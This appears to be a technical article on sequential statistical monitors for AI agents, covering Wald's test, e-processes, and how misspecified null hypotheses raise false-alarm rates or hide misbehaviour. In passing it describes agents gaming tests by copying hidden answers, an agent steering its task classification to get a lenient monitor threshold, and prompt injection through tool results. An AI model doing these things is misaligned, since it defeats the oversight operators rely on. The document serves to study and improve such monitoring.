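# Composite and misspecified null hypotheses in statistical monitoring of agent behaviour

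## How a sequential monitor turns scores into an alarm with an error limit

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly running a command, reading the result and picking the next command. A monitor is a separate program that checks these actions and raises an alarm when they look unacceptable. Some monitors use a statistical test, and their designers promise that an agent behaving acceptably will set off the alarm with probability at most α, often 5%. That promise depends on a mathematical description of acceptable behaviour, called the null hypothesis. A null hypothesis is simple if it contains one probability distribution and composite if it contains many. It is misspecified if it leaves out distributions that acceptable behaviour produces or includes ones that it should not. Most tasks have many acceptable solutions, so the null for an agent is nearly always composite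 and easy to misspecify. A misspecified null can push the actual false alarm rate above α.

Many deployed monitors have no guaranteed error limit. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation, warns that the system may overlook problems and may flag legitimate work, but gives no error rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a measured rate. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier that screens its coding agent's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions. This rate is per action, so if errors were independent, about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 actions would contain at least one. Anthropic lets the agent try another approach after a block, and acknowledges that ending the session each time would be a serious problem for long tasks.

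The limit on false alarms has to cover the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor "anytime α-valid" if the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run, even an endless one, is at most α. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) aim for this kind of limit for language-model agents. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) derives one for agents that use tools, but it holds only "under the acceptable-risk regime", and composite and misspecified nulls cause problems with that condition.

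### From actions to evidence

The agent produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of its actions and what it observes after each one. A second model, called the verifier or judge, reads the trajectory so far and scores each step. The monitor converts each new score into a multiplier and uses it to update a running measure of the evidence that the agent is misbehaving. When this measure reaches a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

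Suppose a judge scores each step as either "flag" or "clean", and flags are independent from one step to the next. It flags 2% of steps when an agent behaves acceptably, mostly odd-looking but harmless commands, and 6% when an agent misbehaves. The null hypothesis is then "each step draws a flag with probability 2%", and the alternative hypothesis, which describes misbehaviour, is "each step draws a flag with probability 6%". Both hypotheses are simple, whereas "each step draws a flag with probability 2% or less" would be a composite null, with one distribution for every rate from zero to 2%.

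Composite nulls can be far less restrictive than that. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies the same pipeline to software that follows an object through a video. The null requires only that the expected tracking quality in each frame, given the frames before it, is at least a chosen tolerance. Any distribution of quality scores with a high enough mean satisfies this null, and the distribution may change from frame to frame.

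The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability that a monitor ever raises an alarm on an acceptable agent. Power is the probability that it raises one on a misbehaving agent. Statisticians write β for the probability of a miss, so power is 1 − β. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but also has zero power, so α alone is not enough to judge whether a monitor is useful.

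### Why an ordinary test fails when the monitor repeats it

A textbook test fixes the number of observations in advance. For example, the analyst collects 100 steps, computes a p-value (the probability, under the null, of data at least as extreme as those observed), and rejects the null if the p-value is below 5%. A monitor of agents cannot wait for step 100, because harm may come at step 12. It could instead recompute the p-value after every step and sound the alarm the first time it drops below 5%, but these repeated checks can raise the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

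With the 2% judge, this goes wrong almost at once. A flag on either of the first two steps gives a p-value under 5%, and so do two flags anywhere in the first 18 steps. Each check alone would raise a false alarm for fewer than 5% of acceptable agents, but checking after every step raises one for 7.8% of them by step 18, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm and no later check cancels an earlier alarm.

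The false positive rate grows with the number of unadjusted looks at the data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating trial data raise a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates a survey experiment with no real effect and tests it after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test wrongly found an effect in about 35% of 1,000 simulated surveys, while a test built for continuous checking did so in fewer than 5%. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), someone who keeps collecting data and stops at the first p-value below a fixed α can reach a Type I error of 100%. This is because random fluctuation, given unlimited time, eventually carries the test statistic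 past any fixed threshold.

### Wald's two boundaries

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test designed for data that arrive one at a time, the sequential probability ratio test or SPRT. Write p₀(x) for the probability of score x under the null and p₁(x) for its probability under the alternative. The likelihood ratio after n steps is

Λₙ = [p₁(x₁)/p₀(x₁)] × [p₁(x₂)/p₀(x₂)] × … × [p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)],

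which measures how many times more probable the scores so far are under the alternative than under the null. The test starts from Λ₀ = 1 and uses two boundaries, a high one A and a low one B. It stops and rejects the null once Λₙ ≥ A, stops and accepts the null once Λₙ ≤ B, and otherwise takes another observation.

The boundaries follow from a short counting argument. Collect all the score sequences that end in rejection. Each is at least A times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so their total probability under the alternative, which is the power, is at least A times their total probability under the null, which is the false-alarm rate. The sequences that end in acceptance obey the reverse inequality with B. Hence

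1 − β ≥ A·α and β ≤ B·(1 − α).

If Λₙ always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities, and solving them gives A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). In practice the computer adds logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, and the test continues for as long as

log(β/(1 − α)) < log Λₙ < log((1 − β)/α).

For α = 5% and β = 10%, A is 18 and B is about 0.105. Their natural logarithms are 2.89 and −2.25.

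Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low as an SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The closed-form boundaries are slightly off, though, because real data overshoot them. For example, a single score can carry Λₙ from 15 to 45 without touching 18. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's formulas guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β and that the false-alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β), which is 5.6% rather than 5% in the example above.

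### The version that stops only to raise an alarm

A lower boundary doesn't suit a monitor, because accepting the null at step 40, for example, would mean switching the monitor off while the agent goes on acting. Setting β to zero lowers this boundary to zero, which the evidence never reaches, and makes the upper boundary 1/α. The resulting one-sided test either raises an alarm or keeps running. If the agent misbehaves in a way that matches the alternative, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability one. With α = 5%, it raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

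In the running example, each flag multiplies the evidence by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each clean step multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, about 0.959. Here is a run of ten steps with three flags.

| Step | Judge's score | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.959 | 0.96 |
| 2 | clean | 0.959 | 0.92 |
| 3 | clean | 0.959 | 0.88 |
| 4 | flag | 3 | 2.65 |
| 5 | clean | 0.959 | 2.54 |
| 6 | clean | 0.959 | 2.44 |
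| 7 | flag | 3 | 7.31 |
| 8 | clean | 0.959 | 7.01 |
| 9 | clean | 0.959 | 6.72 |
| 10 | flag | 3 | 20.17 |

The monitor raises the alarm at step 10, when the evidence barely crosses the threshold. With one more clean step before the third flag, the evidence would have been only 19.3, and the alarm would have required a fourth flag.

Three flags in ten steps are rare for either kind of agent. An acceptable agent sets off the alarm within ten steps in 0.09% of runs, and a misbehaving one in 1.9%. Most detections come much later. How much later depends on the growth rate, which is the average increase per step in the logarithm of the evidence when the agent is misbehaving. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) explains that, for a simple null and a simple alternative, this rate equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,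 a standard measure of how easily data tell two distributions apart, and that no valid test has a higher rate. Here it is 0.06 × log 3 + 0.94 × log(0.94/0.98), or about 0.027. The logarithm has to rise by log 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes at least 112 steps on average, and up to about 150 when the evidence overshoots the threshold. When the agent is acceptable, the logarithm falls by about 0.019 per step on average.

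### Why the limit holds

This monitor wrongly alarms on at most 5% of runs. The proof takes three lines, and the result is known as Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

**Line 1.** Under the null, one step multiplies the evidence by 1 on average. Each possible multiplier p₁(x)/p₀(x) turns up with probability p₀(x), so the average is

Σ p₀(x) × p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1.

For the judge in the example, that is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1.

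In line 2, we freeze the evidence when it first reaches 1/α. Each step multiplies the evidence by a factor that averages 1 before freezing and equals 1 afterwards. The evidence starts at 1, so its expected value is still 1 after any number of steps N.

**Line 3.** On the runs that have raised an alarm by step N, the frozen evidence is at least 1/α. On all other runs it is at least zero. Its expected value is therefore at least (1/α) × P(alarm by step N), and since that expected value is 1,

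P(alarm by step N) ≤ α.

The bound is the same for every N, so it also applies to the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm, however long the agent runs.

Line 1 assumes that the null is right when it cancels p₀(x). The p₀(x) in front is the frequency with which the deployed agent actually produces score x, and the p₀(x) in the denominator is the value the designer entered into the monitor. They cancel only if they are equal, which is what the null hypothesis claims. This step also relies on independence, because the average multiplier must be 1 at each step given everything that happened before it. The reasoning in lines 2 and 3 does not depend on assumptions about the agent. If the real flag rate is higher than 2%, the average multiplier is greater than 1 and the 5% limit no longer follows.

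Even with a correct null, the true false-alarm rate is usually below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) replaces Ville's inequality with an exact formula that accounts for the gap. If a likelihood ratio goes to zero under the null on runs without an alarm, as this one does, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is 1 divided by the average evidence at the moment of a false alarm. The evidence here crosses 20 only on a flag, which triples it, so it is between 20 and 60 at the alarm, and the true rate is between 1.7% and 5%.

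Designers can use that slack to gain power if they know how long the run will be. In one of de la Peña and colleagues' examples, the null is a 50% rate, the alternative is 60%, and monitoring ends after 150 observations. A threshold of 20 gives a false-alarm rate of 2.95% and power of 64%. Lowering it to 13.15 raises the false-alarm rate to 4.99% and the power to 71%, but the guarantee then holds only through observation 150.

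### Test supermartingales, e-values and e-processes

Lines 2 and 3 work for any running score, including a likelihood ratio, that starts at 1, never goes negative and does not rise on average at any step under the null. Such a score is called a test supermartingale. If its average stays exactly level under the null, as the likelihood ratio's does, it is also a test martingale. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) interpret a test martingale as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the null at odds that are fair if the null is true. If the gambler wins a fortune, either the gambler was very lucky or the null is false. When the null is true, the chance of ever reaching twenty coins is at most one in twenty.

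Under a composite null, the condition must hold for every distribution in the set. The running example meets it for the null "2% or less". If the real flag rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.98, so the evidence tends to shrink and the 5% limit still holds.

An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. When the null is true, an e-value therefore reaches 20 or more with probability at most 5%. An e-process is a running score whose value at any stopping time is an e-value. A stopping time is a stopping point chosen by a rule that uses only the data seen so far. An operator can therefore check an e-process after each action, stop on a hunch, or extend the run because the evidence looks interesting, and the probability of a false alarm at a threshold of 20 is still at most 5%.

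Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but the reverse is false. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, under which a score is an e-process if, for each distribution in the null, some test supermartingale for that distribution stays at or above the score. The supermartingale can differ between distributions. The score may rise on average at some steps under some of the distributions, as long as it never exceeds the supermartingale for that distribution.

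## Turning "acceptable behaviour" into a null hypothesis

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only for the distributions inside the null hypothesis, so a designer has to decide which distributions count as acceptable behaviour. Published monitors use different definitions, and two of them can give opposite results for the same agent.

Suppose a coding agent has spent six months on routine edits, such as renaming functions and fixing small bugs, and its operator then asks it to look for weaknesses in the company's login service. The agent scans ports, sends malformed requests and writes a working exploit in a sandbox, all as instructed and with no more harm than before. The operator considers this acceptable, but the judge scores these steps as more suspicious than the routine edits. Whether an alarm here would be false depends on the choice of null hypothesis.

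| Null hypothesis | A false alarm is an alarm on | Is the null true of the security work? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores come from one distribution fitted to good runs | a run whose scores come from that distribution | No, because the scores have changed |
| Scores follow the distribution seen in runs with a correct final result | a run that would have ended correctly | Only if the past successes included similar security work |
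| New runs are exchangeable with runs from a reference period | a stream of runs whose order carries no information | No, because the tasks have changed |
| The harm rate is at most a reference rate plus a tolerance | an agent whose harm rate is within that limit | Yes |

Designers can also write the null as a set of transition models, which give a range for the probability of each next state.

### One distribution fitted to good runs

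Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, build a monitor from successful runs alone. They test it mainly on an agent that handles airline and retail customers. They record the agent's activations, the internal numbers the language model computes, just before each action, and calculate their mean and standard deviation over trusted runs. A step's score is its distance from that mean in standard deviations, and a run's score is its highest step score. The monitor flags a run that scores above the (1 − α) quantile of the trusted runs, with α set to 10% in the main results. The false alarm limit of α then holds for new successful runs that resemble the trusted ones.

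Successful security work may look different from successful routine edits. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that their reference does not transfer cleanly between domains or remain valid when the agent changes, so each deployment needs its own calibration and periodic rechecks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) sets stricter conditions. Calibration and monitoring must share the same prompt distribution, model, hardware and serving software, and the reference data must come from a period when the server was known to be benign. Changing only the agent's tasks would break the condition on prompts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift after deployment.

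### Scores from runs that end well

Sadhuka and colleagues define the null by the outcome of a run. Their null is that S, the sequence of judge scores in a run, comes from P₁, the distribution of S when the final output is correct. A false alarm is an alarm at any step of a run that would have ended correctly. Scores within a run may depend on each other in any way.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) uses a similar null, covering runs that, in hindsight, could have proceeded without intervention. The paper tests a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The monitor wrongly intervened in 13.64% of the runs that needed no help and saved about a third of the tokens.

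The null "the final output will be correct" can be true of every security task the agent completes even when the scores on those tasks don't follow P₁, which the designer learned from successful routine edits. The mathematical guarantee covers only the null defined by P₁. Chen and colleagues state the necessary assumption that past and future runs of the same class are exchangeable, which rules out a systematic shift between them.

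Correctness is also an imperfect stand-in for acceptability. If a coding agent passes its tests by copying the hidden answers, its final output may count as correct, and the designer has then guaranteed that the monitor will raise no alarm on that run with probability at least 1 − α. An agent that honestly gives up falls outside the null, so an alarm on it counts as a successful detection. Such runs are common. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found only 66 with a step that made the goal unreachable. In the other 530, the agent stopped with the goal still within reach, often by handing the customer to a human.

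### Exchangeability with a reference period

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. A designer who uses exchangeability as the null does not need to know the distribution of scores, only that it stays the same.

The test ranks each new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank into a p-value, which is small for unusually suspicious scores. If the sequence is exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor then multiplies its evidence by κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The average multiplier is

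∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = 1,

so the evidence is a test martingale. With κ = ½, a p-value of 1% multiplies the evidence by 5 and a p-value of 50% multiplies it by 0.71. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) provides software for this test, and *WATCH* (2025) explains that designers can build such tests on top of any prediction model.

The move to security work breaks exchangeability. A move to easier and safer work would break it too, because the null hypothesis rules out good changes as well as bad ones.

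Exchangeability can also fail when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied monitors of this kind on programs that forecast time series. On clean data, with α at 5%, the monitors raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. One cause was overlap in the data. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values the monitor scored them against, and their errors rose and fell together. In a simulation that isolated this effect, the test raised alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs without overlap and in 58 or 59 of 60 with it.

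These were forecasts, not agents, but a judge that rereads the whole trajectory after each action also works from heavily overlapping inputs. Steps also have a natural order, since an agent usually reads code before editing it. Exchangeability is therefore more plausible for whole runs than for the steps within a run.

### A harm rate with a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do no harm. The user chooses a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the risk is the expected loss. Write R_S for the risk on the source data, where the developer tested the model, and R_T for the risk on the target data, where the model now works. The hypotheses are

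H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol against H₁: R_T > R_S + ε_tol.

The tolerance ε_tol is the increase in risk that the user is willing to ignore, such as five percentage points. In a relative version, the limit is (1 + ε_tol) × R_S. If the target distribution keeps drifting, the null is instead that the running risk, the average expected loss so far, stays within the limit at all times.

Wald's SPRT does not suit this problem because it needs the exact distribution of the data under each hypothesis. Extensions to composite hypotheses still require known distributions for the test statistic and a likelihood the analyst can maximise. The null here contains every distribution with a low enough risk, and an analyst cannot specify them all.

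Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two confidence bounds instead. Before deployment, they use labelled source data to compute an upper bound U on R_S, which is wrong with probability at most δ_S. During deployment, they compute a lower bound Lₜ on R_T after each observation, and the probability that this bound is ever wrong is at most δ_T. The monitor raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε_tol. If the null is true, this can happen only when at least one bound is wrong, so the false-alarm rate is at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof assumes a bounded loss and independent observations, but it doesn't require a model of how the data may shift.

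In a simulation with 1,000 labelled source examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on the new error had to exceed the old measured error by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm. The experiments on images separated harmful from benign shifts. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on blurred, scribbled-over or displaced ones, with a tolerance of ten points. Only displacement consistently harmed its accuracy, although it is arguably the mildest of these changes to a human eye. For photographs with three levels of fog, only the densest was consistently harmful. All of these shifts, including the benign ones, violate exchangeability with the clean images.

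For the coding agent, this null matches the operator's concern most closely, but someone has to determine whether each run caused harm. If a judge does this, the null is about judged harm, not true harm. Averaging over time also hides sudden changes. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks with a 1% harm rate, its rate then jumps to 10%, and the limit is 3%. The running risk takes another 286 tasks to exceed the limit and make the null false. To detect such changes sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. This procedure no longer guarantees a small chance of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which is only 20 when δ = 5%.

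A tolerance can also apply to the size of a change in behaviour, whatever its direction. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to an approved model and to its current version, and score both answers, for example for toxicity. Their null is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. For scores b and b′, the evidence grows by the factor

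(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores. They define the distance as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network in a fixed class can produce. Under the null, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, and the average factor is at most 1. With ε = 0, the test kept false detections below 5% and caught almost 80% of even the least altered of the models fine-tuned to remove their safety training. However, a model that became much less toxic would violate this null too.

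### When an auditor chooses the cases

An auditor who looks for weaknesses chooses each new case based on earlier results. Such an audit cannot test average performance. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks and always fails at the other 5%. If the auditor finds that 5%, twenty tries there give twenty failures, as they might for an agent that fails at half of its tasks, so the results are compatible with almost any average.

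Zhou and colleagues therefore test a "model's null" that every group of tasks making up at least a share ε of use has an average score of at least q. In each round the auditor chooses any such group, draws a random task from it and records a pass or a fail. A pass multiplies the evidence by (q − d)/q and a fail by (1 − q + d)/(1 − q), where d is a margin fixed in advance. As with the null "2% or less" for the judge's flags, the average multiplier is 1 at the boundary, here a pass rate of exactly q, and lower for any higher pass rate. Under the null, every group that the auditor can pick passes at a rate of at least q, so the evidence is a test supermartingale under any strategy and any stopping rule. The argument requires the task to be drawn at random within the group, so it does not cover a prompt that the auditor picks already knowing that it fails.

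Zhou and colleagues applied this to a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With q at 83%, the pipeline passes on average but still violates the model's null. In a separate simulation using science questions, an auditor who knew the weak area needed only about 15 to 25 observations to expose it.

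Failing to reject the model's null does not show that a system is robust. To test for robustness, Zhou and colleagues add an "auditor's null", the hypothesis that within a budget of m rounds the auditor's strategy will settle on groups that score below q. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can reject it before round m with probability above α, because until then the auditor might still find a weakness. A pass is also weaker evidence when the auditor is less skilled. In the simulations, auditors with weak fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failing group.

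### Average limits and limits for each type of task

A false-alarm limit has the same problem as average performance. Suppose 90% of the coding agent's tasks are routine and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, while 10% are security tasks and it wrongly flags 32% of those. The overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

The monitor meets a 5% limit even though it interrupts almost a third of acceptable security work.

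If a type of task has share w and false-alarm rate r, its contribution w × r cannot exceed α, so r can be as high as α/w. For a type with a 10% share and α = 5%, the maximum is 50%. If the share is 5% or less, the monitor could flag every task of that type and still meet the limit. The overall false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If security tasks grow to half of the agent's work, the overall rate rises to 17%, even if the monitor and the way the agent handles each type stay the same.

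*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an uneven distribution of this kind on AgentDojo, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. With a 5% budget, a monitor that used only visible information raised false alarms in two of 75 cases, or 2.67%. Both were in tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.29%. Two alarms are too few to estimate the Slack rate precisely, but they illustrate how false alarms can be concentrated in one type of task even when the overall rate is low.

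A stronger guarantee limits the rate for every type separately. The designer can set a different threshold for each type, which requires enough acceptable examples of each and a reliable way to recognise the type. An agent that can influence how the monitor classifies its task can steer itself towards the most lenient threshold. Types can also always be split further, so a limit for security work as a whole may still allow too high a rate for exploit writing. Zhou and colleagues' minimum share ε is one way to stop this subdivision.

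The promise must also specify whether it covers each action, each attempt or the whole task, because false alarms accumulate over a run.

### Nulls that are too narrow or too wide

A null that leaves out acceptable behaviour is too narrow and causes extra alarms on good runs, as the distribution fitted only to routine edits does. Widening the null removes these alarms but usually slows detection, because the evidence can grow only on data that are improbable under every distribution in the null.

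A null hypothesis that includes unacceptable behaviour is too wide and reduces the monitor's power. This can happen by accident when the reference data contain unnoticed misbehaviour. Suppose a designer sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of 100 supposedly good runs, of which 30 are undetected failures. Even if every failure scores higher than every success, only the ten highest-scoring failures exceed the threshold, so the monitor will catch about a third of similar failures. Naagarajan and Streif found that their activation scores remained useful with about 30% unlabelled failures in the reference data, but a threshold taken from such data may still be too high.

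A sequential test is weakened in the same way. The judge in the earlier example flags 2% of an acceptable agent's steps and 6% of a misbehaving agent's. If a quarter of the reference steps come from misbehaving agents, the designer will estimate the acceptable agent's flag rate as 3%. The growth rate then falls from 0.027 to 0.012, and the average wait for an alarm at α = 5% rises from at least 112 steps to at least 248.

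Some designers widen the null on purpose. Shim (2025), in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance*, includes all effects too small to matter in the null, so that an online experiment does not end in favour of a change with a real but negligible effect. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a new version of an agent has become worse, instead leaves a gap between the hypotheses. In its example, the null is a pass rate of at least 90% and the alternative is a pass rate of at most 80%. An agent with a pass rate of 85% fits neither hypothesis, and the log-likelihood ratio rises by only about 0.004 per trial on average, so the test can take a very long time to decide.

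### Missed harm and the reversed test

The false-alarm limit α does not limit how often a monitor misses harm. One of Gao's monitors used the agent's average activations and ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one in about 92% of random pairs. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it raised no false alarms but detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. α is also not the share of alarms that are false. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of their monitor's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% of runs failed.

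To limit missed harm, a designer can reverse the hypotheses. The null becomes "the agent is behaving unacceptably", and rejecting it clears the agent. Sadhuka and colleagues note that their method also works in this direction, where α limits the probability of failing to flag an unsuccessful run. Until the test rejects the null, the operator has to treat the agent as unsafe, perhaps by approving each action by hand.

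The reversed null must contain every form of misbehaviour that the limit on missed harm is supposed to cover, including forms nobody has seen yet. Suppose one of them produces the same scores as good behaviour. A valid test still clears this misbehaving agent with probability at most α, but because the scores are identical, it also clears a good agent with probability at most α, which makes the test useless.

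A null about rates does not require a description of each form of misbehaviour. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests the null that a model's failure rate is at or above a limit, and bounds the probability of false clearance using the hardest case, a rate exactly at the limit. An operator who sees no harm needs 299 independent runs to reject "at least 1% of runs cause harm" at α = 5%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The result applies only to the average over similar tasks, so 299 routine edits would not clear the coding agent for security work.

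### Does a wrong null inflate the Type I error rate?

Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, argues that a misspecified null model does not inflate the Type I error rate. His argument, which concerns scientific research, depends on defining that rate as the frequency with which a researcher would reject a true null in an imagined long series of random samples, where random sampling is the only source of error. This definition assumes that the null model is correct, so a mistake in the model cannot change the rate. The mistake leads instead to what Rubin calls a theoretical error, or a Type III error, in which neither hypothesis adequately describes the data.

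He is right under that definition. A monitor's 5% Type I error rate refers to samples from its fitted distribution, so it doesn't change when the agent moves to security work. When the monitor flags that work, it correctly rejects a false null. But the designer promised the operator few alarms on acceptable agents, not just on samples from the fitted distribution. If the monitor flags 32% of acceptable security runs, the operator has to deal with those interruptions even though they don't count as Type I errors.

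Rubin's distinction between bad luck and a false null helps an operator choose a remedy. Gao's main activation monitor had a false-alarm budget of 10% but raised alarms on safe attempts in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more alarms would be 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so bad luck is a poor explanation. A smaller α protects against bad luck, but when the null is false it may only delay the alarm while the evidence keeps growing. The operator would do better to change the null, for instance by adding acceptable security runs to the reference data or by testing the harm rate.

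Rubin also holds that theoretical errors, unlike statistical ones, cannot be quantified, because scientists do not fully know the populations they study. An operator is in a better position, because reviewers can collect runs they consider acceptable, replay them through the monitor and count the alarms for each type of task. The count reflects both random variation and a wrong null, but only for the types of work the reviewers thought to collect.

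## What a wrong likelihood ratio does to the false-alarm rate

An operator can replay acceptable runs to count the false alarms that a wrong null causes. For a simple judge, a designer can also calculate them in advance. In the running example, the false-alarm limit is 5%, but an error of one percentage point in the assumed flag rate raises the actual rate to at least 24%.

The monitor in that example assumes that the judge flags 2% of an acceptable agent's steps and 6% of a misbehaving agent's. Write p₀ for the first rate and p₁ for the second. Each flag multiplies the evidence by p₁/p₀ = 3, each clean step multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, and the alarm sounds at 20. Suppose that an acceptable agent's real flag rate is r, perhaps because its new tasks look odder than the old ones, and that flags are still independent from step to step. The average multiplier is then

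r × p₁/p₀ + (1 − r) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 + (r − p₀)(p₁ − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)),

which comes to 1 + 2.04 × (r − 0.02). Every extra percentage point of flags adds about 0.02 to the average multiplier.

### Three ranges of the real flag rate

If r is 2% or less, the average multiplier is at most 1, the evidence is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality keeps false alarms at or below 5%. Above 2% the proof fails, but what happens next depends on a second quantity, the drift. This is the average change in the logarithm of the evidence per step:

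r × log 3 + (1 − r) × log(0.94/0.98).

The drift is negative for small r and reaches zero at r ≈ 3.65%. Above that rate the logarithm grows without limit, so any acceptable agent with such a rate will set off the alarm if it runs for long enough.

Between 2% and 3.65%, the average multiplier is above 1 even though the logarithm of the evidence falls on average. This happens because the evidence shrinks in most runs, but in a few runs a cluster of flags makes it very large, which raises the average. An operator who watched a handful of runs in this range would see the evidence drift towards zero, as it should, and might conclude that the monitor was sound.

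The drift has a simple interpretation. Write D(a‖b) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a from b. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, shows that the drift equals

D(real‖null) − D(real‖alternative),

so the evidence grows when the real distribution is closer to the alternative than to the null. A flag rate of 4% lies halfway between 2% and 6%, but its divergence is 0.0079 from the null and only 0.0040 from the alternative. An acceptable agent with that flag rate therefore looks more like the assumed misbehaviour than like the assumed good behaviour. As Choi stresses, crossing the threshold supports the alternative only relative to the null and does not identify the cause of the change.

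Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove a corresponding result for Wald's test with two boundaries. They let the data come from distributions other than the two that the test assumes. If the drift under the real null distribution has the wrong sign, the probability of wrongly rejecting the null tends to 1 as the boundaries move outwards. Wider boundaries make errors rarer in a correctly specified test, but here they make errors more likely, because a longer test is less likely to reach the correct boundary by chance. By the same theorem, a test with wide boundaries almost always clears a misbehaving agent whose scores are closer to the null than to the alternative.

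### The false-alarm rate when the drift is still negative

Suppose the real flag rate is 3%. The average multiplier is 1.02, so Ville's inequality does not apply to the evidence itself. It does apply to a suitable power of the evidence, a device that Wald used to study his own test. Raising the multipliers to a power h below 1 shrinks the large ones most, and the designer picks the h that brings the average back to exactly 1:

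0.03 × 3^h + 0.97 × (0.94/0.98)^h = 1.

The solution is h ≈ 0.347. The evidence raised to this power is a test martingale at the real flag rate, and the evidence reaches 20 exactly when its power reaches 20^h. Ville's inequality then gives

P(alarm) ≤ 20^(−h) = α^h = 0.05^0.347 ≈ 35%.

The exact formula of de la Peña and colleagues gives the probability of an alarm as 1 divided by the average of this martingale at the moment of the alarm. The evidence is below 60 at that moment, so the probability is at least 60^(−h), or 24%. The monitor was meant to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of acceptable agents, but it does so on between 24% and 35% of them.

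The same calculation works for any flag rate below 3.65%.

| Real flag rate | Average multiplier | Drift per step | h | Probability of ever raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | −0.030 | 1.99 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 2% | 1.000 | −0.019 | 1 | 1.7% to 5% |
| 2.5% | 1.010 | −0.013 | 0.65 | 7% to 14% |
| 3% | 1.020 | −0.007 | 0.35 | 24% to 35% |
| 3.5% | 1.031 | −0.002 | 0.08 | 73% to 79% |
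| 4% | 1.041 | +0.004 | none | 100% |

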